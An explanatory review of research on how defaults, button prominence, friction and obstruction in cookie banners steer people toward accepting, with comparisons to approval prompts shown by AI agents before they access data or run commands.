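# Nudging toward acceptance in consent prompts, from cookie banners to AI agent approvals

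## What a consent prompt is and how its design can favour "yes"

A consent prompt is any screen that asks a person to allow or refuse something. Examples include cookie banners on websites, phone requests for camera access and, more recently, requests for approval before an AI agent runs a command or opens a mailbox. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, operating other software as it goes. Designers choose which answer comes first, which button is brighter, and what happens if the person ignores the prompt. These choices can change how many people say yes, even when the question stays the same. Researchers have studied this effect mostly on cookie banners, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

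A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads back later. Some cookies only keep track of a shopping basket. Others let advertising companies recognise the same browser on many sites, and cookie banners ask whether the visitor accepts those. Banners are so common because of European law. Article 5, *Confidentiality of the communications*, of the EU's ePrivacy Directive forbids storing information on a person's device, or reading what is already there, unless that person has received clear information and consented. It exempts only what a network needs to transmit a communication and what a service strictly needs to do something the user has explicitly requested. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, added only high-level conditions for valid consent. That left website owners a lot of freedom to try out designs, as Bielova (2022)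 explained to the French data protection authority in *Survey of academic studies measuring the effect of dark patterns*.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026 that would drop the consent requirement for purposes such as audience measurement and device security. Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position.

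An approval prompt is a consent prompt in which an AI agent asks its user to allow an action or access to data. It usually appears while the agent is doing something the user asked for. Say a traveller tells an agent to find out when a hotel expects her. The confirmation is in her mail, so the agent stops and shows the prompt "Allow the agent to read your email?" The user can usually choose some version of "Allow once", "Always allow" or "Deny". "Always allow" is a standing grant, a permission that also covers future requests. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance from Amazon Web Services for teams that build such screens, also includes an intermediate option, "Allow for this chat", which lasts as long as the conversation. How often the prompt appears depends on the agent's permission mode, a setting that determines which actions need the user's approval.

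### The features that tilt a prompt

Two invented prompts, described here in their plainest form, are the starting point for the design changes that follow. The website of a local paper, the *Gazette*, opens with a box about advertising cookies and three buttons of the same size and colour: "Accept all", "Reject all" and "Settings". The agent's box about email has its three answers, which also look alike. Both boxes have a cross in the corner.

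The default is what happens if the person makes no active choice, or the option already selected for them. On the *Gazette*'s settings page, the switch for advertising cookies could start on, so that a reader who opens the page and presses "Save" agrees to advertising without touching the switch. On the agent's box, "Always allow" could have keyboard focus when the box appears, so that a traveller who hits Enter while typing would give the agent permanent access to her mailbox. Cloudscape Design System warns designers against setting the focus this way for risky operations. It also recommends that, if the user never responds, the system should default to cancelling the request and report that nothing ran.

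Prominence is how strongly colour, size, order or position draws attention to one option. The *Gazette* makes "Accept all" a green button and "Reject all" a small, grey underlined link. The agent's vendor puts "Always allow" at the top in solid blue and "Deny" underneath in pale text. In both prompts, every option is still available and takes one click. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) lists ways experimenters have varied prominence in banners, including highlighted accept buttons, larger buttons and links in place of buttons. It argues that visual manipulation is too complex for an experiment to capture well.

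Friction means the extra clicks, reading or time that one option requires compared with another. Clicking "Reject all" might open a second box that explains that advertising pays for local journalism and asks whether the reader is sure, while "Accept all" opens nothing. The agent's "Deny" might open a form that asks for a reason. Agent prompts also have friction that no designer has to add. A user who picks "Allow once" will see the same question the next time the agent needs the mailbox, perhaps four times in one task. "Always allow" stops the questions, so the narrower permission takes more effort.

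Friction can also protect people. Cloudscape Design System advises designers not to ask users repeatedly about a tool they already trust. It also advises making "yes" take more effort before an agent does something irreversible, for instance by having the user type a confirmation before the agent deletes a database.

Obstruction is friction created by taking an option off the first screen, so that reaching it takes extra steps. The *Gazette*'s box now has "Accept all" and "Manage options", and "Reject all" is on the page that "Manage options" opens. Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, built banners like this for an experiment, in which participants could choose "Do Not Agree" only after selecting "Manage options". Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?*, reproduce a banner from the news site HuffPost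 that went further, with an "OK" button on the first screen and the refusal at the end of seven screens. An AI agent's approval box would also obstruct refusal if it offered "Allow once", "Always allow" and "More", with "Deny" under "More".

Dismissing a prompt means closing it without choosing, for example by clicking the cross in the corner. The default then applies, so the same click can have opposite results. A reader who closes the *Gazette*'s box gets only the necessary cookies if the site's default is refusal, but all of them if the site counts closing as agreement. A traveller who closes the agent's box would probably expect the agent to stay out of her mailbox and tell her that it is skipping that step, but a vendor could build the agent to go ahead anyway.

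### Nudges, dark patterns and persuasion

A nudge is a design feature that shifts choices without removing any option or changing what is at stake. The term comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and a standard example is a retirement plan that enrols employees automatically and lets them leave. The green button and the preset switch are both nudges. Obstruction also counts, though only barely, as long as people can still reach the option. Charging readers a fee for refusing cookies is not a nudge, because it changes what is at stake.

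This definition doesn't specify who benefits. A preset switch can turn tracking off as easily as on, and *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) gives examples that help users, such as software that pushes people to back up their data or change a leaked password.

A dark pattern is a design that steers people toward a choice that serves the designer and that they might not otherwise make. Whether a design is a dark pattern therefore depends on who benefits and what people would have done with a different screen, not on the layout alone. Many dark patterns are also nudges, but some are not, such as a button that does something other than its label promises or a prompt with no way to refuse.

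Scholars have not agreed on a definition of "dark pattern". Mathur and colleagues compared 19 definitions from research papers, bills and regulators. Eight did not mention the designer's role, and ten did not mention benefit or harm. Scholars also disagree about whether the designer must intend to steer people. EU law does not require intent. The Digital Services Act, in the passage that *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023) takes as its starting point, covers practices that distort or impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect", but its ban applies only to online platforms. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which is not yet law. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that Article 10 would forbid every trader with an online interface to design it in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers.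 In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), the legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues list AI agents among the matters on which they have yet to judge whether the proposal would protect consumers well.

The usual rule of thumb is that nudges serve the user and dark patterns serve the provider. *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (2023) offers this rule but warns that the boundary can be fuzzy. In an agent prompt, for example, a preselected "Always allow" spares the traveller repeated interruptions, and she may really want fewer questions. But it also gives the vendor a product that feels faster and reaches more of her data.

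Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on the use of dark patterns* describes how regulators divide deceptive designs into content-based patterns, which work through what the text tells people, and interface-based patterns, which work through how the screen presents it. Persuasion, in the philosophical sense, is an open appeal to someone's conscious judgement. "The agent needs your email to find the hotel booking" is persuasion because it gives a reason that the traveller can evaluate. A prompt whose text is false is deceptive, however its buttons look. Other prompts encourage acceptance without giving a reason. *Dark Patterns in the Interaction with Cookie Banners* (2021) discusses a real banner whose accept button reads "Yes, I'm happy", while the button that leads to the privacy settings has a neutral label. A refusal button that read "No, I'd rather search for it myself" would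 work by mild embarrassment, a technique that designers call confirmshaming.

An experimenter who changes the colour of a button and the sentence above it at the same time cannot tell which change affected people's choices. This is a good reason to hold the content of the text constant, as Graßl and colleagues did.

### Why a high rate of "yes" needs a comparison

Suppose nine in ten of the *Gazette*'s readers accept all cookies. This acceptance rate, the share of people shown a cookie banner who accept all cookies, does not by itself show that anyone has manipulated them. Some readers don't mind tracking. Some like the paper and want it to earn money. Others want the box gone and would press whatever was nearest. With agents there is a further reason to expect a lot of agreement. The traveller set the task herself, the agent can't finish it without her mail, and she would probably say yes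 to a prompt of any design. The grant rate, the share of permission or approval prompts that end in permission being given, could be very high with no steering at all. (It counts prompts, where the acceptance rate counts people, so one busy user who answers forty prompts weighs forty times as much as a user who answers one.)

An investigator needs a second, neutral version of the same prompt, with all options on the first screen and none favoured. Bielova explains that in banner studies, this version presents "accept" and "reject" in exactly the same way. The wording of the banner on the page for the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) comes close, offering "I accept all cookies" and "I accept only necessary cookies". If visitors are randomly assigned to the neutral version or the one that favours "yes", the two groups should be alike in how much they mind tracking, and a difference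 in their answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the design.

In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 readers accept when they see the *Gazette*'s neutral banner, and 660 of another 1,000 accept when they see the version with the green button. The acceptance rate rises from 60% to 66%, which is an increase of 6 percentage points, or 10 percent of the original rate. Both figures describe the same 60 extra readers, but "10 percent" sounds like more. The 66% rate alone doesn't show how much the button changed, because 600 of those 660 people would have accepted anyway if the green button put nobody off.

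Even a neutral design doesn't reliably show what people want. Years of banners that offered no real choice may have trained visitors to press "accept" by reflex, even when the banner is fair. Mathur and colleagues add that preferences are unstable and differ between people, which makes it hard to specify a baseline for what a user "would have" chosen. The layout also can't treat both options exactly alike, because one button has to come first.

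The problem is worse for agents. When a prompt has three equal buttons marked "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny", two of them grant access, so a user who clicked at random would grant it two times in three. Cloudscape Design System uses a menu for how long the permission lasts and separate buttons for "Allow" and "Cancel". This gives yes and no one button each, but the menu still has to start on some setting, which acts as a default.

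### Who designs the prompt

On websites, the party that wants consent also designs the prompt. The *Gazette*, for example, wants to set cookies and decides where "Reject all" goes. Websites often use a consent management platform, a company that supplies ready-made consent banners and records the answers. Bielova names both website owners and these suppliers among those who have used design to increase acceptance.

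Phones and browsers work differently because the platform designs the prompts for other parties' requests. A map app can choose when to ask for a phone's location, but the operating system draws the prompt and gives every app the same buttons, so the app's maker cannot turn the refusal into a grey link. The platform's owner may have its own reasons for preferring a particular design, but it is not the one asking for the location unless the app is also its own.

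The vendor of an AI agent designs the agent's consent prompt. If the agent needs access to a mailbox, the vendor chooses the buttons, writes the sentence above them, sets the default and decides whether the prompt appears at all. Like the *Gazette*, the vendor both makes the request and designs the prompt. When another company holds the mail, the agent may also have to get through that company's permission screen, which the vendor does not control.

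The "yes" serves a different purpose in each case. A reader who accepts advertising cookies gives the *Gazette* something it can use to earn money from a third party. The traveller gives an agent access to her mailbox to get her own errand done, and if the agent then deletes the wrong folder, the vendor may lose a paying customer. Neither the arrangement alone nor an experiment with cookie banners can show whether a vendor gains when users grant more access, because that depends on how the vendor makes its money and on what goes wrong after a careless "yes".

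## Experiments with cookie banners on single sites and in online panels

Five projects published between 2019 and 2024 compared versions of a cookie banner that differed in defaults, prominence or friction. One tested visitors to a German e-commerce site, one ran in participants' own browsers, and three recruited paid participants on online platforms. In all five, at least one design change affected people's choices. The results conflict on which changes have an effect, most visibly on whether a brighter "accept" button does.

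### Taking "reject all" off the first page

Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested obstruction on pages that people were visiting anyway. Their 40 participants lived in the United States, were mostly students and had an average age of 26. Each installed a browser extension that showed an invented consent pop-up on every fourth page they opened. Some pop-ups were banners, and others blocked the page until the participant answered. Some offered "accept all" and "reject all" together, while others offered only "accept all" on the first page and put the option to refuse on a later one. Every participant saw each of the four combinations four times, so the researchers could compare each person's answers across versions.

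Removing "reject all" from the first page raised acceptance by 22.0 percentage points on the blocking pop-ups and 23.1 points on the banners. For the blocking pop-ups, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that would fit the data) was 14.9 to 29.0 points, so the effect is large even at the low end. Whether the pop-up blocked the page made no measurable difference to acceptance.

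The likely reason is that few participants looked any further. In this experiment and a second one with the same people, participants followed the link to more options only 88 times in 1,280 answers. Some complained afterwards that the pop-up had forced them to accept, although they could have refused on the next page.

The second experiment added information to the first page. A list of purposes lowered acceptance by 8.8 points, a list of companies by 20.0 points, and both lists together by 11.9 points. The company names themselves may have caused part of the drop, because the researchers had copied them from real sites and some were strings of gibberish.

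Nouwens and colleagues had a small and unusual sample of forty people, recruited through one researcher's personal network and a university mailing list. They chose Americans so that real European banners would not appear on top of the invented ones, but this meant the participants had less practice with such banners than Europeans do. An email had told the participants how the pop-ups worked and asked them to answer according to their preferences. The researchers excluded another eight people who said that being in a study had affected their answers, including some who had accepted in order to give the researchers more data.

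Congiu, Moscati and Scacchi (2024) found a similar gap in *Digital Nudging and Cookie Rejection*, though their evidence is weaker. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. In February 2022, participants saw a banner with one button for accepting all cookies and one for rejecting the unnecessary ones. In October 2023, different participants saw a banner with "Manage cookies" in place of the reject button. With "accept" as the more eye-catching button both times, 27% refused on the first banner and 1% on the second. Some of that drop may come from differences between the two groups, which took part 20 months apart.

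### Preselected boxes and the position of the banner

Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, had by far the largest sample, 82,890 visitors to one German-language e-commerce site between November 2018 and March 2019. Software on the site showed visitors different banners in rotation. Visitors did not know about the study when they saw the banner, and they could ignore the banner and keep reading.

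In the first of three experiments, researchers showed 14,135 visitors the same two-button banner in different positions on the screen. A box in the bottom left corner got a response from 37.1% of the visitors who saw it, compared with 9.6% for a bar along the bottom and 2.9% for a bar along the top. The researchers suspect that a box at the lower left covers the text visitors came to read, while a bar at the top mostly covers the logo. Position mainly affected whether visitors responded. In every position, more of those who responded accepted than declined.

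The second experiment had more than 36,000 visitors. Some of its banners listed types of cookie, or the companies behind them, with a box beside each and a button to submit the choice. Visitors who pressed the button without changing the boxes accepted everything if the boxes were ticked in advance and nothing if they were empty. About 30% of phone users and 10% of computer users accepted everything when the boxes were ticked in advance, compared with fewer than 0.1% when they were empty.

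More extreme figures from this experiment also circulate, 83.55% acceptance with ticked boxes and 0.16% with empty ones. Nouwens and colleagues quote them as plain acceptance rates, but they are shares of only the visitors who accepted everything or declined everything, 1,380 people in one case and 1,239 in the other. They exclude everyone who ignored the banner or picked only some boxes.

To check whether their site was unusual, Utz and colleagues obtained about 3 million records from Cookiebot, a consent management platform, covering 2,000 websites. Counted the same way, 98.84% accepted when the boxes were pre-ticked and 5.59% when they were empty. This matches the pattern on their own site, although it was not an experiment because the websites had chosen their own settings. The comparison is of limited use as a guide to lawful banners, since the GDPR explicitly rules out pre-ticked boxes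 as a form of consent.

In this experiment, 50.8% of phone users and 26.9% of computer users accepted when the banner had a highlighted "Accept" button and no way to decline. When it also had a "Decline" button, 45.6% and 20.1% accepted, according to the breakdown by Congiu and colleagues. Removing the option to decline therefore added only 5 to 7 percentage points, compared with the 22 or 23 that obstruction added in the American experiment.

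The results differ partly because the percentages were calculated differently. The German figures are shares of everyone who loaded the page, including the many who never responded, while the American figures are shares of answers. Pressure to answer may also contribute, because the American extension showed an ignored pop-up again up to five times. Visitors who can ignore a banner and keep reading don't have to accept, even when the banner offers no other choice.

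The third experiment varied the text for 32,225 visitors. The banner mentioned either "cookies" or "your data", with or without a link to the privacy policy. The differences were small, but the experiment was poorly suited to detecting them because all versions used unticked boxes, and at most 0.1% of visitors accepted everything.

The obvious weakness of all three experiments is that they took place on one site. Most of its visitors arrived from a search engine, and about 85% left within ten seconds. People could behave quite differently on a site where they have an account, or one they read every morning.

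### Buttons, links and labels

Berens, Dietmann and colleagues (2022), in *Cookie Disclaimers*, tested the prominence of the refusal option at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They recruited 521 people through Clickworker, another platform for small paid tasks, and told them the study was about website design. Each participant saw one banner before the questionnaire. "Accept" was always a button. The refusal was a matching button, a less prominent button, a more prominent button, or a text link in the middle or at the end of the explanation. Refusing always took one click, so the versions differed in prominence but not in friction.

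About 90% of people accepted when the refusal was a link, compared with 57% when the buttons matched. Berens and colleagues express such differences in odds, the number of people who accept for each one who refuses. The odds were 5 to 12 times as high with a link as with the various buttons, but the share of people who accepted rose by much less. At 57% there are about 1.3 acceptances for each refusal, and at 90% there are 9, so the odds rise nearly sevenfold while the acceptance rate rises by 33 points.

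Thirteen participants in the link groups wrote afterwards that they had seen only one option, so some people apparently never noticed the link. For them, its low prominence worked much like obstruction, even though the link was on the screen and let them refuse in one click.

A 2021 field experiment by Bauer and colleagues, summarised by Congiu and colleagues, found an effect in the same direction. Acceptance on a company's website rose from 20% to 37% when the banner had a large green "accept" button and only a link for refusing. The banner changed size, colour and format together, so the 17-point increase is the effect of all three combined.

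The label on the refusal option also affected acceptance. In the Karlsruhe experiment, the odds of accepting were 2.5 times as high when that option read "Reject" as when it read "Only necessary cookies". The researchers think "Reject" may sound as if the site will stop working, and 41 participants said concern about whether the site would work was a reason for their choice. A paragraph recommending marketing cookies had no detectable effect, and only about a third of participants said they had read the explanation.

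The participants were waiting to start a paid questionnaire, and some said they had accepted to get to it. Others trusted the site because a university or Clickworker backed it. Acceptance was therefore probably higher than it would be on an unfamiliar shop's website, though this should affect all the versions alike. Each of the 40 combinations of layout, label and text also had only about 13 participants, too few to show whether a particular label matters more with a particular layout.

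Congiu and colleagues used colour and wording to try to make acceptance less accessible. All 358 people in their main experiment saw two buttons, one black and one light grey. The labels were either "Reject non-necessary" and "Accept all cookies" or the more awkward "Don't accept non-necessary" and "Don't reject non-necessary". With the plain labels, 73% accepted when the accept button was black and 66% when the refusal button was black, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The awkward labels lowered acceptance to 55% when the accept button was black and to 20% when the refusal button was black.

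The researchers interpret the awkward labels as discouraging thoughtless clicking. People took longer over them, typically 12 or 13 seconds instead of 6 to 8. But those who took longer were no more likely to refuse, which counts against the idea that reflection led them to protect their privacy. Congiu and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for the jump to 80% refusal. People who could not work out what the labels meant may have used the black button as a cue. If so, the 80% refusal rate reflects what people wanted no better than the 27% rate under the ordinary labels. The experiment also had no neutral version for comparison, because one button was always black.

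### Eight banners tilted both ways

The two experiments in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* combined all three nudges: a default, a colour and an obstruction. Each could be present or absent, which gives eight possible banners. In the first experiment, 228 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through the research platform Prolific, gave their first impressions of eight invented news sites. Each site opened with one of the eight banners, and once the participant answered it, the site appeared for three seconds.

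Participants agreed to tracking 93.8% of the time, and only 4% varied their answer between sites. The estimates for all three nudges pointed toward more acceptance, but none was distinguishable from zero. For obstruction, plausible effects ranged from halving the odds of agreeing to multiplying them by about eighteen, so the estimate is far too imprecise to show that obstruction is harmless.

For the second experiment, Graßl and colleagues recruited 255 people and reversed the designs. The preselected option and the blue option were now both "Do Not Agree", and "Agree" was behind "Manage options". Agreement fell to 53.2%, and 36% of participants varied their answers. Preselecting refusal doubled the odds of refusing, obstructing acceptance multiplied them by about two and a half, and colour had no measurable effect.

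The fall of about 41 points between the experiments compares two separate samples, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each one. It is also larger than those comparisons would suggest. Starting from 6% refusing, multiplying the odds of refusal by two and then by two and a half gives about 25%, well below the 47% who refused on average. This rough arithmetic ignores differences between participants, but it suggests that another factor contributed. The second group may have been less willing to accept from the beginning. Or perhaps people who met several banners that favoured refusal kept refusing when the next one did not. In the first experiment, the previous answer did predict the next one well, though people with steady preferences would produce the same pattern.

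Designs that favour privacy do not necessarily produce considered refusals. Participants later misremembered 2.6% of their decisions in the first experiment and 15.3% in the second. Berens, Bohlender and colleagues (2024) noticed something similar in *Cookie disclaimers*, a further report on the 521 Karlsruhe participants. Several people who had seen a highlighted refusal button thought they had accepted everything, when they had in fact refused by pressing the bright button as usual.

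In both British experiments, obstruction also made people feel slightly more in control of their data, whichever answer was behind "Manage options". The researchers suspect that the word "manage" caused this. Designers who ask users how much control they feel could therefore rate a banner that hides one answer above a banner that shows both.

### Why highlighting "accept" works in some studies and not in others

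Sample size explains much of the disagreement. In the German field experiment, highlighting "Accept" beside a plain "Decline" raised acceptance from 41% to 45.6% on phones and left it almost unchanged on computers, at 20.9% and 20.1%. About 4,000 visitors saw each version, some 3,000 of them on phones. By a rough calculation, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 2.5 points between groups of 3,000, so the 4.6-point increase on phones is probably real.

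The Karlsruhe experiment had about 100 people for each layout, so the margin of error on the difference between layouts is about 14 points. The paper's totals imply that roughly 64% accepted when "accept" was the highlighted button, against 57% when the buttons matched. That 7-point difference is larger than the one on the German site, but in a sample this small it could be due to chance. Berens and colleagues contrast their result with the earlier one and suggest that people may since have learned to avoid the bright button, but the two results are compatible without any such change.

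The measured effect of highlighting also depends on the comparison version. Comparing a banner that has a bright "accept" button with one that has a bright "reject" button is about twice as strong a manipulation as comparing it with one that has two equal buttons. In Karlsruhe, the stronger contrast produced a gap of about 21 points. The same kind of contrast on Mechanical Turk, with plain labels, produced a gap of 7 points. With around 90 to 110 people for each version, a single true effect between those two figures could have produced both results.

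The second British experiment found no colour effect, and this result is harder to dismiss because the range of plausible effects was fairly narrow. Participants had to select an option and then press "Continue", so colour may have mattered less than it does when one press on a bright button removes the banner. None of these experiments tested that explanation. Together, they suggest that colour alone changes the choice of a few people in every hundred, and that effects are much larger when the refusal option no longer looks like a button.

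### Habit as a limit on measurement

When 94% of people already agree, a design can add at most 6 points. This ceiling best explains the result of the first British experiment, since two of the same three design features worked when they encouraged refusal instead. The American participants accepted 55% of the time overall, so their answers could move in either direction.

There is also direct evidence of habit. In Karlsruhe, 80 of the 521 participants gave routine as a reason for their choice, and 125 said they wanted to be done quickly. On the German e-commerce site, 13 of the 61 survey respondents who had clicked the banner said they had done so out of habit. Four of the 40 Americans always accepted, explaining that they wanted the window to go away.

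Graßl and colleagues suspect that people agree even to fair banners out of habit. If so, older designs still affect how people respond to a neutral banner, and comparing it with one that nudges them to agree understates what design has done over the years. The explanation is plausible, but their experiments cannot separate habit from indifference to tracking, because either would make people press "Agree" eight times in a row.

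Habit does not explain every weak result either. On the German site, only 41% of phone users accepted when the two buttons were equal, so acceptance could have risen much further, but the highlighted button added less than 5 percentage points.

### Whether all three levers have a strong effect

Defaults, prominence and friction each had a strong effect, meaning 20 points or more, only under particular conditions. Friction has the most consistent support, provided that people have to answer. Defaults had a very strong effect where a single click confirmed boxes that were already ticked, and the effect was larger on phones than on computers. For prominence, replacing a button with a link had a strong effect compared with a neutral design, but changing a colour did not.

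| Lever | Study | Sample | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction: no "reject all" on the first page | Nouwens and colleagues | 40 US residents | Acceptance up 22.0 and 23.1 points |
| Friction: "Manage cookies" replaces the reject button | Congiu and colleagues | 90 and 98 paid workers, 20 months apart | Refusals down from 27% to 1% |
| Default: boxes ticked in advance | Utz and colleagues | About 4,000 visitors per version, one German site | Full acceptance up from under 0.1% to about 30% on phones and 10% on computers |
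| Prominence: "accept" highlighted, compared with equal buttons | Utz and colleagues | About 4,000 visitors per version, one German site | Up 4.6 points on phones, down 0.8 on computers |
| Prominence: "accept" highlighted, compared with equal buttons | Berens and colleagues | About 100 paid participants per version | Up about 7 points, within chance |
| Prominence: refusal as a link, compared with equal buttons | Berens and colleagues | 214 with a link, 95 with equal buttons | Up about 33 points |
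| Prominence: refusal highlighted instead of "accept" | Congiu and colleagues | About 90 paid workers per version | Acceptance down 7 points, within chance |
| All three, favouring acceptance | Graßl and colleagues | 228 UK participants | 93.8% agreed overall, no effect detected |
| All three, favouring refusal | Graßl and colleagues | 255 UK participants | Odds of refusing doubled by the default and up two and a half times with obstruction; no effect of colour |

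### The distance from ordinary browsing

People on paid platforms see a banner while earning a fee rather than while trying to reach something they want to read. The banners in Karlsruhe and on Mechanical Turk stored no cookies whatever the participant chose, and each participant gave only one answer. The British participants gave eight answers in about ten minutes, on sites they would never see again. Luguri and Strahilevitz instead told participants that they had been automatically signed up for a costly identity-theft protection service, a setting that Graßl and colleagues considered hard to generalise from.

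A design's effect in percentage points is more likely to carry over to other settings than the acceptance rate itself. Neutral or nearly neutral banners produced 57% acceptance in Karlsruhe, 41% among phone users on the German site and 21% among its computer users. These rates differ too much for any one of them to be a reliable estimate of how many people actually want cookies.

Ordinary browsing also mixes sites people trust with sites they have never heard of. Eight of the Americans said their choice depended on how much they trusted the site or the companies, and on how sensitive the data was. An experiment on one site cannot show how choices vary with trust across sites. The browser extension came closest because it followed people across the sites they normally used, but it had 40 participants, and they knew that someone was recording their answers. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin later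 ran a field experiment over a week of ordinary browsing.

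## A field experiment across a week of ordinary browsing

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, followed 563 people in the United States through a week of their own browsing to see how they answered banners both on sites they trusted and on sites they had never heard of. They recruited the participants on Prolific and paid them $7.50 each. Participants installed Cookie Manager, a Chrome extension that showed a consent banner on the sites they visited, in place of the site's own if there was one. When a participant accepted or refused, the extension entered the same answer in the site's real consent form if it could find one, so the choice took effect on those sites. When a participant closed the banner with the cross in the corner, the extension left the site's settings unchanged.

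Each time a participant reached a new site, the extension picked one of six designs at random, so the researchers could compare the same person's answers across designs. The neutral design stacked three buttons, with "Cookie settings" at the top, then "Accept all", then "Reject all". Neither main answer came first, although "accept" still came before "reject". One design moved "accept" to the top, another moved "reject" there, and a third put "accept" at the top and greyed out the other buttons. The last two used obstruction: one left "reject" off the first screen, and the other left off "accept". The obstruction was fairly mild, because participants who opened the settings could accept or refuse everything with one more click.

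Participants first visited 20 assigned sites, which ranged from Facebook and Amazon to a little-known weather site called MerrySky. They were told to wait for the banner and respond as they normally would. They then browsed freely for a week, and the banner appeared on 42% of the sites they visited. The assigned visits produced 11,075 recorded choices, and the free browsing produced 12,610. The rates below are shares of these choices, not of people.

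### Hidden options, order and colour

With the neutral design, acceptance was 65% on the assigned sites and 61% in free browsing. Refusals fell further, from 24% to 14%, while dismissals rose from 8% to 22%. The remaining 3% in each phase accepted only some types of cookie. The table shows how each of the other designs changed these shares, in percentage points. Changes in parentheses could easily be due to chance.

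| Design | Assigned sites: accept | Refuse | Dismiss | Free browsing: accept | Refuse | Dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (share of choices) | 65% | 24% | 8% | 61% | 14% | 22% |
| "Reject" hidden, "accept" on top | +8.3 | −17.8 | +3.9 | +5.4 | −9.4 | (+1.9) |
| "Accept" hidden, "reject" on top | −46.4 | +19.3 | +23.3 | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| "Accept" on top | (+2.0) | (−0.7) | (−1.0) | +3.8 | (−0.1) | −4.1 |
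| "Reject" on top | (+0.3) | (+1.4) | −1.2 | (+0.4) | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| "Accept" on top, others greyed out | +3.5 | (−1.7) | (−1.2) | +3.1 | (−1.6) | −2.0 |

The introduction to the October 2025 paper gives the drop in refusals as 17.8% and 9.4%, but the results table shows that these figures are percentage points. On the assigned sites, refusals fell from 24% of choices to about 6%, a relative drop of 74%. Lin (2026), the January revision in *Designing Consent*, corrects the wording.

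Hiding "reject" removed far more refusals than it added acceptances. Some of the people it deterred picked individual types of cookie in the settings, and others closed the banner. The design that hid "reject" also had "accept" at the top, which caused part of the rise in acceptance. The fairest comparison is therefore with the design that had "accept" at the top but left "reject" visible. In free browsing, most of the refusals lost in this comparison became dismissals, which rose by 6.0 points. Acceptance rose by only 1.7 points, which could be chance.

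Hiding "accept" had a similar but larger effect. Acceptance in free browsing fell by 43 points and dismissals more than doubled, while refusals rose by only 9 points. Websites that want data have no reason to use this design, but the result shows that when people could not see the answer they wanted, most left the question unanswered rather than search for that answer or choose the opposite one.

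The order and colour of the buttons changed acceptance by less than 4 points. When the other buttons were greyed out, acceptance was 1.5 points higher on the assigned sites and 0.7 points lower in free browsing than when "accept" was simply put at the top. The margin of error is about 2 points, so a large effect is unlikely. These estimates are much more precise than those from the online panels, and they agree with the small effect of highlighting on the German site.

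Participants also accepted about 7 percentage points more often on assigned sites that they normally visited, and less often on adult, political and government sites. When asked why they had accepted, 38.6% said they trusted the site. The designs had about the same effect on popular and obscure sites, so well-known companies gained no extra advantage from them. Differences between people were, by the researchers' estimate, more than five times as large as differences between sites.

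### What a dismissal is worth

Out of every 100 visits in free browsing with the neutral banner, visitors accept all cookies in 61, refuse in 14, accept some types of cookie in 3, and close the banner in 22. The site can track 61 visits in full if it treats closing the banner as refusal, or 83 if it treats it as acceptance.

If the site keeps refusal as the default but hides "reject", acceptances rise from 61 to about 66 per 100 visits. A site that hides "reject" and also makes acceptance the default can track about 90 of the 100. Hiding "reject" adds slightly more acceptances when acceptance is the default, because visitors who close the banner when they can't find "reject" then count as accepting.

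The comparison between 22 and 5 is a calculation rather than an experimental result, since the researchers did not randomise the default. It assumes that people would close the banner just as often if they knew what closing did. Websites in the United States normally treat closing as acceptance, but in the survey at the end of the study, 52.2% of participants thought it meant refusing cookies. Another 21.7% thought it meant accepting them, and the rest were unsure. If the people who closed banners had the same beliefs as the other participants, they expected a refusal in 11 or 12 of the 22 dismissals.

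A banner that stated its default clearly would probably turn some of those dismissals into refusals. Even if half became refusals, the default would still account for about 11 visits, twice the gain from hiding "reject".

These beliefs also change how to interpret the low refusal rate in free browsing. Farronato and colleagues reclassified each dismissal by what the participant thought it did. Counted this way, about 30% of choices in both phases were meant as refusals, and 62% or 63% as acceptances. People were apparently no less inclined to refuse while browsing freely, but they more often tried to do so by clicking the cross, which allows cookies on most American sites.

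### Why the effect on acceptance was smaller than before

Nouwens and colleagues found that hiding "reject" raised acceptance by 22 or 23 points, about four times the increase in free browsing here. Both experiments used participants in the United States, so country cannot explain the gap. Chance may explain some of it, since the earlier sample was so small. But even the low end of the earlier estimate's plausible range, about 15 points, is well above the range for free browsing here, about 3 to 8, so there must be other reasons as well. One may be that most of the earlier participants were students.

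The most important reason is probably that few people refused to begin with. With the neutral banner, 14 in 100 free-browsing visits ended in refusal, so hiding "reject" could turn at most those 14 into acceptances. The students accepted 55% of the time overall, which left more room for an increase.

The option to close the banner also reduced the measured effect. People who could not find "reject" could easily close the banner instead, and these dismissals stayed in the total, whereas the earlier percentages counted only answers. Without dismissals, the acceptance rate in free browsing is about 78% with the neutral design and 87% with "reject" hidden. The rise is then 9 points instead of 5, so the way of counting explains part of the gap but not most of it.

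### Asking every 10 minutes or every 60

During the free week, the extension showed some participants a banner at most once every 10 minutes and others at most once every 60. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%. If frequent prompts wear people down, the first group should have accepted or dismissed a larger share of them.

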